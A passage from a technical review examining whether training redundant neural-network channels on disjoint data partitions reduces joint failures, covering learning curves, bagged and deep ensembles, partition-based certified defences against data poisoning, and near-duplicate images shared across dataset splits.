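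The fixed protocol generally gave a higher ratio than the disjoint one, most clearly for neural networks on German Credit. But in several cases, including part of the range of sizes for logistic regression on ACS PUMS, the disjoint protocol's ratio was as high or higher. Bommasani and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to the small number of cases in which every model fails, which makes the ratio unstable.

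The difference between the two protocols disappeared as n grew, which fits the expectation that the sample term shrinks with more data. The ratio itself had no consistent trend, so although the benefit of disjoint data faded, the dependence may not have.

The analogy to redundant channels is loose because the models performed different tasks. One model predicted whether a person had a job and another whether the same person had insurance, so a wrong label in one task does not imply a wrong label in the other. Two redundant channels trained on the same records also share their labels, including the wrong ones, and might gain more from separate data. But inputs that are hard for one channel are more likely to be hard for the other when both do the same task, and neither protocol changes that. The experiment supports the direction of the effect and its decline with size, but its numbers do not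 apply to redundant perception.

### Voting among networks trained on subsets

Several studies apply N-version programming to neural networks, but few isolate the training data. In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) varied the training procedure, the network and the data on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that independent training data contributed most to producing models with few shared faults. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise found that the data mattered and the architecture and initialiser hardly did. Ranking the factors does not show whether splitting the data works better than training every network on all of it.

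In *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019) trained three or five copies of a six-layer network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Each copy learned either from all the images or from a random subset the size of an even share (20,000 images for three copies, 12,000 for five). They repeated each training ten times. The table shows average errors on the 10,000 test images for one of their settings, in which the vote adds up the copies' class probabilities.

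| Training images per network | Networks in the vote | Errors of one network | Errors of the vote | Errors removed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3 | 74 | 64 | 13% |
| 20,000 | 3 | 125 | 100 | 21% |
| 60,000 | 5 | 76 | 63 | 17% |
| 12,000 | 5 | 148 | 119 | 20% |

Voting removed a larger share of the errors when the networks had trained on subsets, as one would expect if their errors overlapped less. But training on subsets also made each network much less accurate. A single network trained on all 60,000 images made only 74 errors. Three networks trained on 20,000 images each made about 100 when they voted, and five trained on 12,000 each did even worse.

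These are voting errors, not joint failures, so they do not show how often at least one network was right. For voting, at least, splitting the data was worse than using no redundancy.

Networks and other classifiers trained on the same data can also differ usefully. Machida trained a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the same 60,000 digits. The best of the three was wrong on 1.09% of the test images, and all three were wrong together on 0.66%. At least one of the other two was therefore right on about four in ten of the images the best one got wrong, without reducing its accuracy. In Machida's other experiments on these digits, every version was wrong on 0.29% of the images when the networks had different architectures, and on 0.42% when the versions received slightly altered copies of the input. The architecture result contrasts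 with the negligible effect of one extra layer in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things, and Machida's figures do not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the random starting weights.

*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies a more realistic application, combining three networks that mark the track ahead of a train in camera images. The networks have different architectures but were all trained on the same set of about 15,500 images. A pixel-by-pixel majority vote matched the true track more closely than the best single network on 32% of the test images. On a dark tunnel image, one network found no track and had a confidence score of 1.0, while the other two found parts of it. The study leaves training on different datasets to future work, so its results do not show what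 effect splitting the data would have on this task.

### A case of near independence

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) reports the lowest dependence in any of these experiments. It presents a method for estimating the accuracy of classifiers without knowing the right answers. The method requires classifiers whose errors are nearly independent, so Corrada-Emmanuel tried to build some.

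The task was to predict from census survey records whether a person had a job. Four networks with the same architecture, each with 416 weights, learned from disjoint sets of people. Each network also received three of the thirteen available features, none of them shared with another network. For example, one used marital status, citizenship and hearing difficulty, and another used schooling, recent moves and cognitive difficulty.

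Corrada-Emmanuel measured the covariance of the errors separately for people with and without a job. Across 4,000 tests of 20,000 people each, the covariances were on the order of 0.01. Two identical classifiers that are right 60% of the time would have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04.

Corrada-Emmanuel gives the full counts for three of the networks in one test. The three values of ρ calculated from these counts are between 0.005 and 0.015 over the whole test. With 20,000 people, the sampling error is about 0.007, so two of the values are indistinguishable from zero.

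In that test, the three networks were wrong on 14%, 31% and 29% of the people, whereas a program that always answered "employed" would have been wrong on only 10%. The best pair was wrong together on 4.2% of the people, close to the 4.1% that independence predicts. Corrada-Emmanuel did not aim for accuracy, so the result shows that near independence is possible on this task but doesn't show that good classifiers can achieve it.

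Corrada-Emmanuel used disjoint people and disjoint features together and did not report results for either alone, but there are reasons to think that the disjoint features produced most of this effect. All four networks together had about 50,000 records for training and validation. A network with 416 weights and three mostly categorical inputs has little capacity to learn the peculiarities of a sample of more than 10,000 people. Two such networks with the same three features would probably learn almost the same rule from different people, and so make almost the same errors.

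Corrada-Emmanuel tried about 100 random ways of dividing the features before settling on one, a search that would have been unnecessary if separating the people had been enough.

Sharkey and Sharkey's engine-fault experiments support the same explanation. Training networks on different measurements usually brought their error correlation close to zero, but training them on separate examples of the same measurement did not. If the features were also responsible for the low covariances in the census experiment, those covariances are evidence for giving channels different kinds of input, but only weak evidence about dividing a pool of images from one type of camera. Two further runs would settle this, one with disjoint people and the same features, and one with the same people and disjoint features.

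### Networks from different partitions learn in the same order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, compared networks throughout training, whereas the experiments so far compared them only at the end. They divided the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST at random into 60 parts of 1,000 and trained 100 networks on each part. After various numbers of passes through the data, they recorded the share of the 100 networks that classified each test image correctly. Averaging these shares over training gives an image's accessibility score, which is high if the networks learn to classify the image early.

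At any given point in training, most test images were classified correctly by either almost all or almost none of the networks trained on the same part. These networks thus learned the test images in nearly the same order, despite their different starting weights. Networks trained on different parts also learned them in nearly the same order, and the accessibility scores from different parts were almost perfectly correlated.

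At the end of training, the share of networks wrong on an image x estimates θ_S(x), the failure probability for training sample S. If every part gave the same θ_S(x), the sample term would be zero. The almost perfect correlation suggests that this term is small compared with the differences between images, even when each network has only 1,000 training images.

However, the measure is not well suited to rare failures. It averages over all of training, including the early stages when the networks still misclassify most images, and ordinary images dominate the correlation. Two partitions could produce almost identical scores and still differ on the few images that fully trained networks get wrong.

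Hacohen and colleagues found that the common order reflects more than how hard the images are for any method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated little with the networks' order. Networks also did not share a common order on artificial images of striped patches or on images with randomly shuffled labels. But different network architectures had similar orders. On ImageNet, the accessibility scores of two modern architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet, had a correlation of 0.97, and those of DenseNet and the older AlexNet had a correlation of 0.87.

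The order therefore seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural images, and a random split changes neither. A different learning method might separate the errors more, as Machida's results also suggest, but it may reduce accuracy too much. Hacohen and colleagues could not extend the AdaBoost comparison to CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet dataset because AdaBoost was too inaccurate on them.

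Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, repeated part of this work with a stricter measure. They divided the number of images that all five networks classified correctly by the number that at least one did. Agreement was well above the minimum that the accuracies imply, and it persisted across four architectures and different batch sizes. It also correlated with image properties such as the number of segments and the strength of edges, which suggests that visual clutter helps make an image hard for networks. Unlike Hacohen and colleagues, Pliushch and colleagues found agreement with random labels too. The study supports the idea of a common order, but all its networks learned from the same images, so it does not test whether that order persists when the training data is split.

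### Denoisers that converge

The clearest demonstration that the choice of training sample can stop mattering comes from denoisers rather than classifiers. A denoiser takes an image with random noise added and estimates the clean image. Diffusion models generate new images by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from pure noise. For *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, with duplicates removed. Each set contained between one and 100,000 images. Both denoisers in a pair then generated images from the same initial noise.

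With up to 100 training images, each denoiser reproduced photographs from its own set, so the two outputs were unrelated. With 1,000 images, the outputs resembled training images with some distortions. With 100,000, the two denoisers learned almost the same function from entirely different photographs and generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled any photograph in either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish between variance, the part of a model's error that depends on the training set, and bias, the part that remains with any training set. In their experiment the variance almost vanished. The size of the bias cannot be inferred from this result, and two networks with no variance and a large bias would always be wrong together.

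Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found an example of such a bias, using artificial images for which they knew what the best possible denoiser would do. The trained networks came close to it but retained some wave-like patterns that it would have removed. Such patterns suit photographs, and the researchers attribute the error to the networks' built-in preference for them. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes explanations from architecture and from optimisation as complementary, because the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. Two channels that differ only in their partition of the training data share both the architecture and the optimiser.

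Two classifiers trained on 100,000 images each could still fail on some different inputs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared whole generated images, where small differences matter little, but a small difference in a classifier's output can change its answer if two classes are nearly tied. Faces are also a narrow subject, and 100,000 photographs cover ordinary ones densely. Two partitions of driving data of the same size may each contain only a handful of overturned lorries, and the networks' outputs for such scenes may still depend on which examples each network received.

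## What splitting costs each network, and what it protects against

When a developer splits a fixed pool of training data, each network gets fewer examples and makes more errors. Splitting helps only if it reduces the overlap between the networks' errors enough to make up for the increase.

### The break-even rule

A learning curve describes how a network's error rate falls as the number of training records n grows. Researchers often fit it with a power law, error = A·n^(−β), where A and β depend on the task and the network. If a developer splits the n records equally among k networks, each network trains on n/k records and its error rate is k^β times what it would be with all n.

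A split therefore reduces joint failures only if the conditional failure probability falls by a factor of more than k^β. For two partitions and β = 0.3, that factor is 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. If the second channel also fails on 70% of the inputs the first gets wrong when both train on the whole pool, that share must fall below 57% for the split to reduce joint failures.

Of the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained, the CIFAR-10 pairs failed this test and the EMNIST pairs roughly broke even.

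Splitting the data doesn't help channels whose errors are already independent. If the errors remain independent after the split, joint failures rise by a factor of k^(2β), or about 1.5 for two partitions and β = 0.3.

### Measured learning curves

How much splitting raises each network's failure probability depends heavily on β. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) found β = 0.62 for a ResNet trained on between 900 and 9,000 images, and quotes 0.35 for ResNets trained on ImageNet. Label quality may explain part of the difference, because people labelled ImageNet by hand and got an estimated 5% of its early labels wrong. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 from another study of deep networks. The table shows how far the conditional failure probability must fall to offset the increase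 from splitting.

| Exponent β | 2 partitions | 3 partitions | 10 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 2.24 |
| 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 4.17 |
| 0.70 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 5.01 |

The CIFAR-10 results of Jiang and colleagues imply that separate training sets of equal size lower the conditional failure probability by a factor of at most about 1.3. If the same limit applies to other tasks and sizes, splitting could give a small gain at β = 0.3 but none at β = 0.62.

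A pure power law overstates how much splitting raises each network's error when some errors persist however much data the network gets. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) notes that this law holds only if the error would eventually reach zero, and adds a constant for the error that remains. If that constant accounts for half of a network's error, halving the data at β = 0.3 raises the total error by 12% instead of 23%. But splitting can do little about errors that more data from the same source would not remove.

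*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) relates the exponent to how common different situations are. Suppose a learner masters a situation by meeting it in training, and the k-th most common situation occurs with probability proportional to k^(−(1+τ)). The share of encounters the learner has not mastered then follows a power law with β = τ/(1+τ). A smaller τ means a heavier tail of rare situations and a flatter curve. A β of 0.3 corresponds to a τ of about 0.43. If K situations are all equally common, the unmastered share after D records is e^(−D/K), which falls much faster. In that case, halving a pool that leaves one situation in ten thousand unmastered would leave one in a hundred unmastered.

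In this model, as with the rare scenes described earlier, the additional errors each channel makes after a split all fall on inputs that the other channel gets right. Both channels are therefore exactly as likely to fail together as if each had trained on the whole pool, whatever the distribution of situations. If the learner needs two examples of a situation, a split makes joint failure more likely, because a pool with one example in each half leaves both channels wrong, although either would have been right with the whole pool.

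The argument extends beyond this model. If extra records never turn a network's right answer into a wrong one, then any input that both channels get wrong after training on the whole pool is one they also get wrong after training on half each, so splitting cannot reduce joint failures. Real networks don't fully meet this condition, because even harmless extra images turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Still, the argument is a reason to look for a benefit from splitting where some records do harm.

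### Bagging and bootstrapped deep ensembles

The practice of giving ensemble members different training data owes much to bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Each member trains on n records drawn with replacement from a pool of n, and the members then vote or average their outputs. Each of these bootstrap samples contains about 63% of the distinct records, some of them several times, so each network loses less data than it would if the pool were cut in half. At β = 0.3, the missing records would raise each network's error by about 15%.

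Breiman, who worked mainly with decision trees, showed that a random forest's error has an upper limit that depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly they are correlated. Randomness is therefore useful only if it lowers the correlation without weakening the trees too much. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised ensembles of separately trained deep networks, trained every network on the entire training set because deep networks usually perform better with more data.

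Bagging's poor record with deep networks does not seem to be due only to each member seeing fewer distinct examples. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the percentage of unique records in each sample and found that bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler baselines. This suggests that varied samples bring little benefit even after accounting for the missing data. The loss of unique records may still explain why an unadjusted bootstrap does worse. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), an ordinary bootstrap had prediction errors between 3% and 38% larger than those of a standard ensemble on all eight regression tasks.

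*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) made the comparison with larger networks. Its datasets included CIFAR images, IMDB film reviews, and EyePACS retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. The table gives test error rates. Both ensembles average their members' outputs with optimised weights.

| Task and network | Best single network, all data | Ensemble, all data | Ensemble, subsampled data |
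|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN LSTM | 14.7% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 8.2% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-10 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 25.5% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-10 | 20.2% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 10.5% | 8.9% | 10.6% |

Subsampling made the ensemble worse in every case. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the retinal photographs, it cancelled the ensemble's entire benefit. These results measure the combined output's error, so the joint failure probability could in principle have fallen.

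Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the variation between networks comes from the data. They gave the training records random weights, which imitates drawing a new sample without discarding any record, and trained several networks with different seeds on each reweighted set. They divided the variation in predicted probabilities into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. The data part was 0.21 times as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on news articles, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on 900 images of skin lesions. The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because averaging over only four seeds leaves some seed variation, which the calculation attributes to the data.

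A developer can therefore get most of this variation by changing the seed, without giving up any training data. Jain and Bates measured uncertainty in predictions rather than errors, but their result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where training on separate data added only a little disagreement.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) disputes the view that resampling is useless, objecting that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles, tasks with little noise, and measures that judge one prediction at a time. It proves that, for a linear model, a suitably designed ensemble with bootstrapping can represent the uncertainty exactly, while one without it can fall short. The objection matters most for noisy data and for decisions that depend on several predictions together. A system could use an ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when to slow down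 or hand over control, but the objection does not show that two bootstrapped channels fail together less often.

Training on subsets saves computation. *The More the Merrier?* (2024) found that when each model in an ensemble of two to four learned from a subset of the data, training used about 46% less energy and accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average. For a safety-critical system, the saving is unlikely to justify the extra errors.

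### Confining bad records

The strongest argument for splitting the data is that a harmful record then reaches only one channel. In data poisoning, the clearest example, an attacker inserts or alters training records to make a network misclassify particular inputs. If both channels train on the whole pool, the same poisoned record can corrupt both.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The method has four steps:

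1. A hash function, a fixed rule that converts a record to a number, assigns each record to one of k partitions. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after division by k.
2. A separate network trains on each partition.
3. All k networks classify a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The margin between the winning class and the runner-up determines how many poisoned records the answer can withstand. This number is the answer's certificate.

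The hash must depend only on the record itself. If the assignment depended on a record's position in the file, one inserted record could push thousands of others into new partitions and change every network. For the same reason, training has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted each partition and fixed its random seed. They gave each partition a different seed because this made the networks' outputs less correlated and the vote more accurate.

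With these precautions, adding or removing one record changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 30 of 50 networks classify a sign as "stop", 11 as "yield", and the rest as something else. A vote that moves from "stop" to "yield" narrows the margin by two. After nine such changes "stop" still leads by 21 votes to 20, so the certificate is nine. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, since the altered version may belong to a different partition. The certificate guarantees that the answer will not change, whatever the bad records contain, but not that the answer is right.

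Splitting the training data lowers accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a benchmark of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The median certificate is the number of added or removed records at which half of the test images still have an answer that is both correct and guaranteed.

| Data | Partitions | Images per partition | Error of one network | Error of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
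| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 23% | 4% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 7% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 26% | 11% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 64% | 44% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 44% | 30% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 65% | 44% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 77% | 55% | None |

More partitions allow larger margins, up to a certificate of k/2 for k partitions, but only while the individual networks remain accurate enough to agree on the right answer. With the traffic-sign data split into 100 partitions, each network was trained on about nine images per class, and both the accuracy and the guarantee collapsed.

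If an attacker can change only labels, the networks can share the images and split just the labels. Levine and Feizi learned image features from the whole unlabelled pool, then trained one simple classifier per partition on those features. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, the vote's error fell from 30% to 9%, and the median certificate was 25 changed labels. However, all the classifiers then depend on the same features, which could make them fail together.

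Later work tried to get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the pool into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several networks in a fixed pattern. A bad record can reach more than one network, but the larger training sets and controlled overlap improve the certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists certified versions of bagging, whose guarantees can be probabilistic, and hash bagging, which aims to protect many predictions at once.

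Splitting the data may already be close to the best possible defense against poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a pool of N. Dividing the pool into N/n partitions of n records each comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided the networks learn as efficiently as possible. Perception networks usually need a lot of data, so under this conjecture a pool of a given size can protect them against fewer poisoned records.

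### What this means for two or three channels

Certifying a vote against hundreds of bad records requires hundreds of networks, far more than a vehicle would run side by side. With three channels, a unanimous vote withstands one bad record, but a two-to-one vote withstands none. A fail-safe pair does somewhat better than a vote between two channels, because a bad record in one partition can change only one channel's answer. If it does, the channels disagree and the system acts safely, unless the other channel happens to make the same error.

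Whether that protection justifies splitting the data depends on how much damage a few records can do. Suppose that each channel fails on 1% of inputs when it trains on the whole pool, and that the conditional failure probability is 0.70. Both channels then fail on 7,000 inputs per million. After a two-way split with β = 0.3, each channel fails on 1.23% of inputs, and if the conditional failure probability drops to 0.62, joint failures rise to about 7,600 per million. To offset this increase, the split must keep one channel free of a fault that would otherwise make both fail on at least 0.06% of inputs. One mislabelled photograph of a bicycle is unlikely to do that much harm, but a poisoned record designed to make the network ignore a common type of sign might.

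### Faults present throughout the pool

The guarantee limits how many networks bad records can affect. A thousand bad records in one partition can change only one vote, but a few scattered across partitions can affect every network. With two partitions and random assignment, the probability that m bad records all land in the same one is 2^(1−m), which is 6% for five records and 0.2% for ten. Near-identical copies of one bad record can also end up in different partitions.

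A mistaken labelling rule usually affects far more records than any certificate covers, and it reaches every partition. If it mislabels 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each of 50 partitions receives about ten mislabelled images. That is about the same proportion as in the full dataset, so all the networks can learn the same mistake, and their vote then returns the wrong class.

Grouping data by source can help if a fault is confined to a source the developer can identify. If all of one annotator's work, or all the recordings from one camera, go into the same partition, a careless annotator or a misaligned camera can directly harm only one channel. Grouping does not help with a faulty instruction that every annotator followed.

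Random faults are less dangerous, and redundant networks can often tolerate them without splitting the data. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues mislabelled, repeated or removed random training records. They then trained seven different architectures on the same damaged data and combined them by majority vote. The table shows the accuracy of the vote, with the best single network's accuracy in brackets.

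| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.8% (99.0%) | 90.3% (92.8%) | 92.4% (94.7%) |
| 30% of labels wrong | 97.6% (95.3%) | 79.9% (72.7%) | 91.6% (89.0%) |
| 30% of records removed | 98.7% (97.1%) | 82.0% (79.4%) | 88.3% (86.4%) |
| 30% of records repeated | 98.8% (99.0%) | 86.9% (84.6%) | 92.0% (93.2%) |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the vote was more accurate than the best single network on all three tasks, although every network had seen every wrong label. Randomly wrong labels have no consistent pattern for the networks to learn, so the networks tend to make different mistakes. In one example, with half of the traffic-sign labels wrong, four of the seven networks misread a 70 km/h sign, but each gave a different wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would reveal the disagreement. When 80% of the labels were wrong, voting no longer helped.

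The row for removed records is directly relevant because a split also leaves each network with less data. On traffic signs, the vote lost about four percentage points when 30% of the records were missing but less than one when 30% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, missing records and wrong labels were almost equally harmful. The CIFAR-10 loss from missing records is much larger than the learning curves above would predict, so something other than the amount of data may have contributed to it. Even so, a two-way split removes half of each network's records, so using one as a precaution against random labelling errors could easily do more harm than the errors themselves.

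## Near-duplicates that cross the split

Disjoint partitions can still share content, because a random split may put near-duplicates on both sides. The two channels then learn from the same scene, and if an annotator mislabelled it in both records, the channels can learn the same mistake.

Researchers have mostly counted near-duplicates between training and test sets, where they inflate measured accuracy. One can use these counts to estimate how much two training partitions overlap.

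### How researchers find near-duplicates

Developers often remove duplicates by comparing file hashes, short codes computed from a file's bytes, but this can miss many of them. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten benchmarks that turn programs' bytes into images to train image classifiers to recognise malicious software. In one of them, MalNet-Tiny, no two files had the same hash, yet 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. The files differed only in parts that the image leaves out, such as a signing certificate.

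Near-duplicates differ in their pixels, so an audit has to compare what the images show. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The auditor then searches the training set for the nearest neighbours of each test image, keeps the pairs that are closer than some threshold, and inspects them by hand. A perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image, can replace the embedding and takes less computation.

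A strict threshold misses many altered copies. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, tested theirs on photographs they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. It detected every unaltered copy with almost no false matches, but only 16% of the altered copies, so their duplicate counts are closer to a minimum. The choice of embedding also matters. Ramos and colleagues preferred the network CLIP, while Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found CLIP's results unsatisfactory and used DINOv2 instead.

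Photographs from one photo shoot are harder to detect, because they can look quite different and still show the same subject. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) looked up the ten training images nearest to an ImageNet validation picture of two dogs playing, and all ten showed the same two dogs. They often found such cases but could not estimate their frequency.

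### Duplicates in CIFAR

Many of the experiments on disjoint data used the CIFAR collections, which contain duplicates. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found the nearest training image for every test image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One annotator checked the pairs from closest to farthest, stopping after 20 consecutive pairs that showed different things. They counted as duplicates exact copies, differently processed versions of one shot, and images whose differences are visible only at second glance.

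By this count, 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate. The duplicate is in the training set for 286 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 891 of CIFAR-100's 10,000. The other duplicates are within the test set. The figures depend on what the annotator counts as a duplicate, and Barz and Denzler mention another team that put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%. They suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees. Rare objects in a driving pool may have the same problem, with many frames showing only a few distinct examples.

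ResNet-110 misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 5.3% of the full test set. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding error rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. Barz and Denzler conclude that the network had memorised the duplicates, but images that people copy and repost may also be easier to classify than average.

Barz and Denzler also replaced all the duplicates in the test sets with new images. ResNet-110's error rate rose from 5.26% to 5.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.05% to 29.24% on CIFAR-100. These increases probably overstate the effect of memorisation. On CIFAR-10 the network made about 51 more errors on the 325 replacement images, an error rate of roughly 16%. That is about three times its rate on the other images, so the replacements were harder than the typical test image. Leaving out the duplicates instead would have raised the error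 rate only to about 5.4%.

On the malware benchmarks, Larson and Leach compared test images that had a near-duplicate in training with test images that had none, and adjusted for the mix of malware families in the two groups. On five of the seven benchmarks, the networks were still 5 to 33 percentage points more accurate on the images with a near-duplicate. On the other two, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

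### Identical images with different labels in ImageNet

A near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set can make a network less accurate. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images (1.6%) have pixel-identical copies in the training set, always with a different label. They infer that ImageNet's creators removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so only copies with conflicting labels remained.

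Ramos and colleagues found nearly the same share of identical images, 1.58%, and another 1.78% that were nearly identical. Of the identical images, 98.6% had a different label in the training set. A ResNet50 network classified only 30% of the identical images correctly, compared with 83% of a random sample of the same size. It correctly classified all 11 identical images whose labels matched.

Ramos and colleagues take this as evidence that networks memorise the training label, but memorisation explains only part of the gap, because many of these images are hard to label. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet50, its accuracy on the 797 images rose from 27% to 40%, still far below its overall accuracy of 76%. Of the 331 conflicting training labels they checked against a list of all acceptable labels for each image, 66% were acceptable.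 Many of the images show two closely related dog breeds or several objects at once.

Near-identical images usually have matching labels. Ramos and colleagues' accuracy figures for near-identical images seem to include the identical ones. Subtracting those leaves about 890 images, of which about 800 have the same label as their counterpart in training. Kisel and colleagues, who reviewed their candidate pairs by hand, counted only 269 near-duplicates in the validation set and also found that the labels mostly agreed.

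Kisel and colleagues also counted identical images within the training set, and this count matters most to a developer who wants to divide that set. They report 5,836 duplicates in groups of two to four, but it is unclear whether this is the number of images or the number of groups. Duplicates make up about 0.5% of the training images if it is the number of images, and at least 0.9% if it is the number of groups.

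### Separate datasets gathered from the same web

Training each channel on a different public dataset may not prevent shared records, because many datasets come from the same websites, often the photo-sharing site Flickr. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, for the test images of five smaller datasets. Identical and near-identical images are counted together here.

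| Dataset | Share of its test images also in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.7% |
| TextCaps | 9.6% |
| ImageNet | 4.6% |
| COCO | 4.6% |
| Flickr30k | 1.8% |

If the 1.7 million training images of OpenImages overlap with LAION at the same rate as its test images, a channel trained on OpenImages and a channel trained on LAION would share about 180,000 images. The smaller datasets also overlap with one another. The OpenImages training set contains identical copies of about 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images.

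The overlap can be far greater between collections on a narrow subject. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined nine public collections of photographs of electronic waste. Of the 79,738 distinct images, 49% had a near-duplicate in another collection. Nearly all of these were in three collections that were versions or re-uploads of one another, so two channels trained on two of those three would not really have separate data sources.

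Earlier studies concluded that such overlaps hardly affect measured accuracy. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found that 11% of ImageNet's validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, and that removing those validation images barely changed the results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) concluded the same for other test sets. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), a network pretrained on ImageNet classified 98.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 98.02% when the 137 images that also appear in ImageNet were excluded.

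But 137 images are too few to change an average over 10,000 much. On CIFAR-100, the same network correctly classified 95.6% of the images that the dataset shares with ImageNet and 87.5% of the others, while its overall accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. A redundant system's joint failures may all lie within a small share of inputs, so a stable average is weak evidence that shared images are harmless to such a system.

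### From test sets to training partitions

A group of m near-duplicates, like the m bad records considered earlier, stays in one half of a random split with probability 2^(1−m). It therefore reaches both halves with probability

1 − 2^(1−m).

For k partitions, the probability that the group reaches at least two of them is 1 − k^(1−m).

| Records in the group | Reaches both of two partitions | Reaches at least two of three partitions | Appears in a given half |
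|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

When a group has records in both halves, each of its records has a near-duplicate in the other half. The second column therefore also gives the probability that a given record in a group has a near-duplicate in the other channel's data.

The CIFAR audit can be used to estimate how often images have duplicates across the split in a real pool. If CIFAR's creators divided their images into training and test sets at random, a training image is as likely to have duplicates as a test image. Suppose a developer cuts the training set in half. If all duplicates come in pairs, an image in one half has a duplicate in the other about half as often as a test image has one in the whole training set. With larger groups of duplicates, the rate approaches the full test-set rate. Between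 1.4% and 2.9% of the images in each CIFAR-10 half would therefore have a duplicate in the other half, and between 4.5% and 8.9% in CIFAR-100.

This reasoning does not apply to ImageNet, whose creators gathered the validation images separately and up to three years later. But Kisel and colleagues' count of duplicates within the training set implies that roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the images in each half would have an identical copy in the other half. The share with a near-identical copy is probably higher.

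### How shared near-duplicates affect two channels

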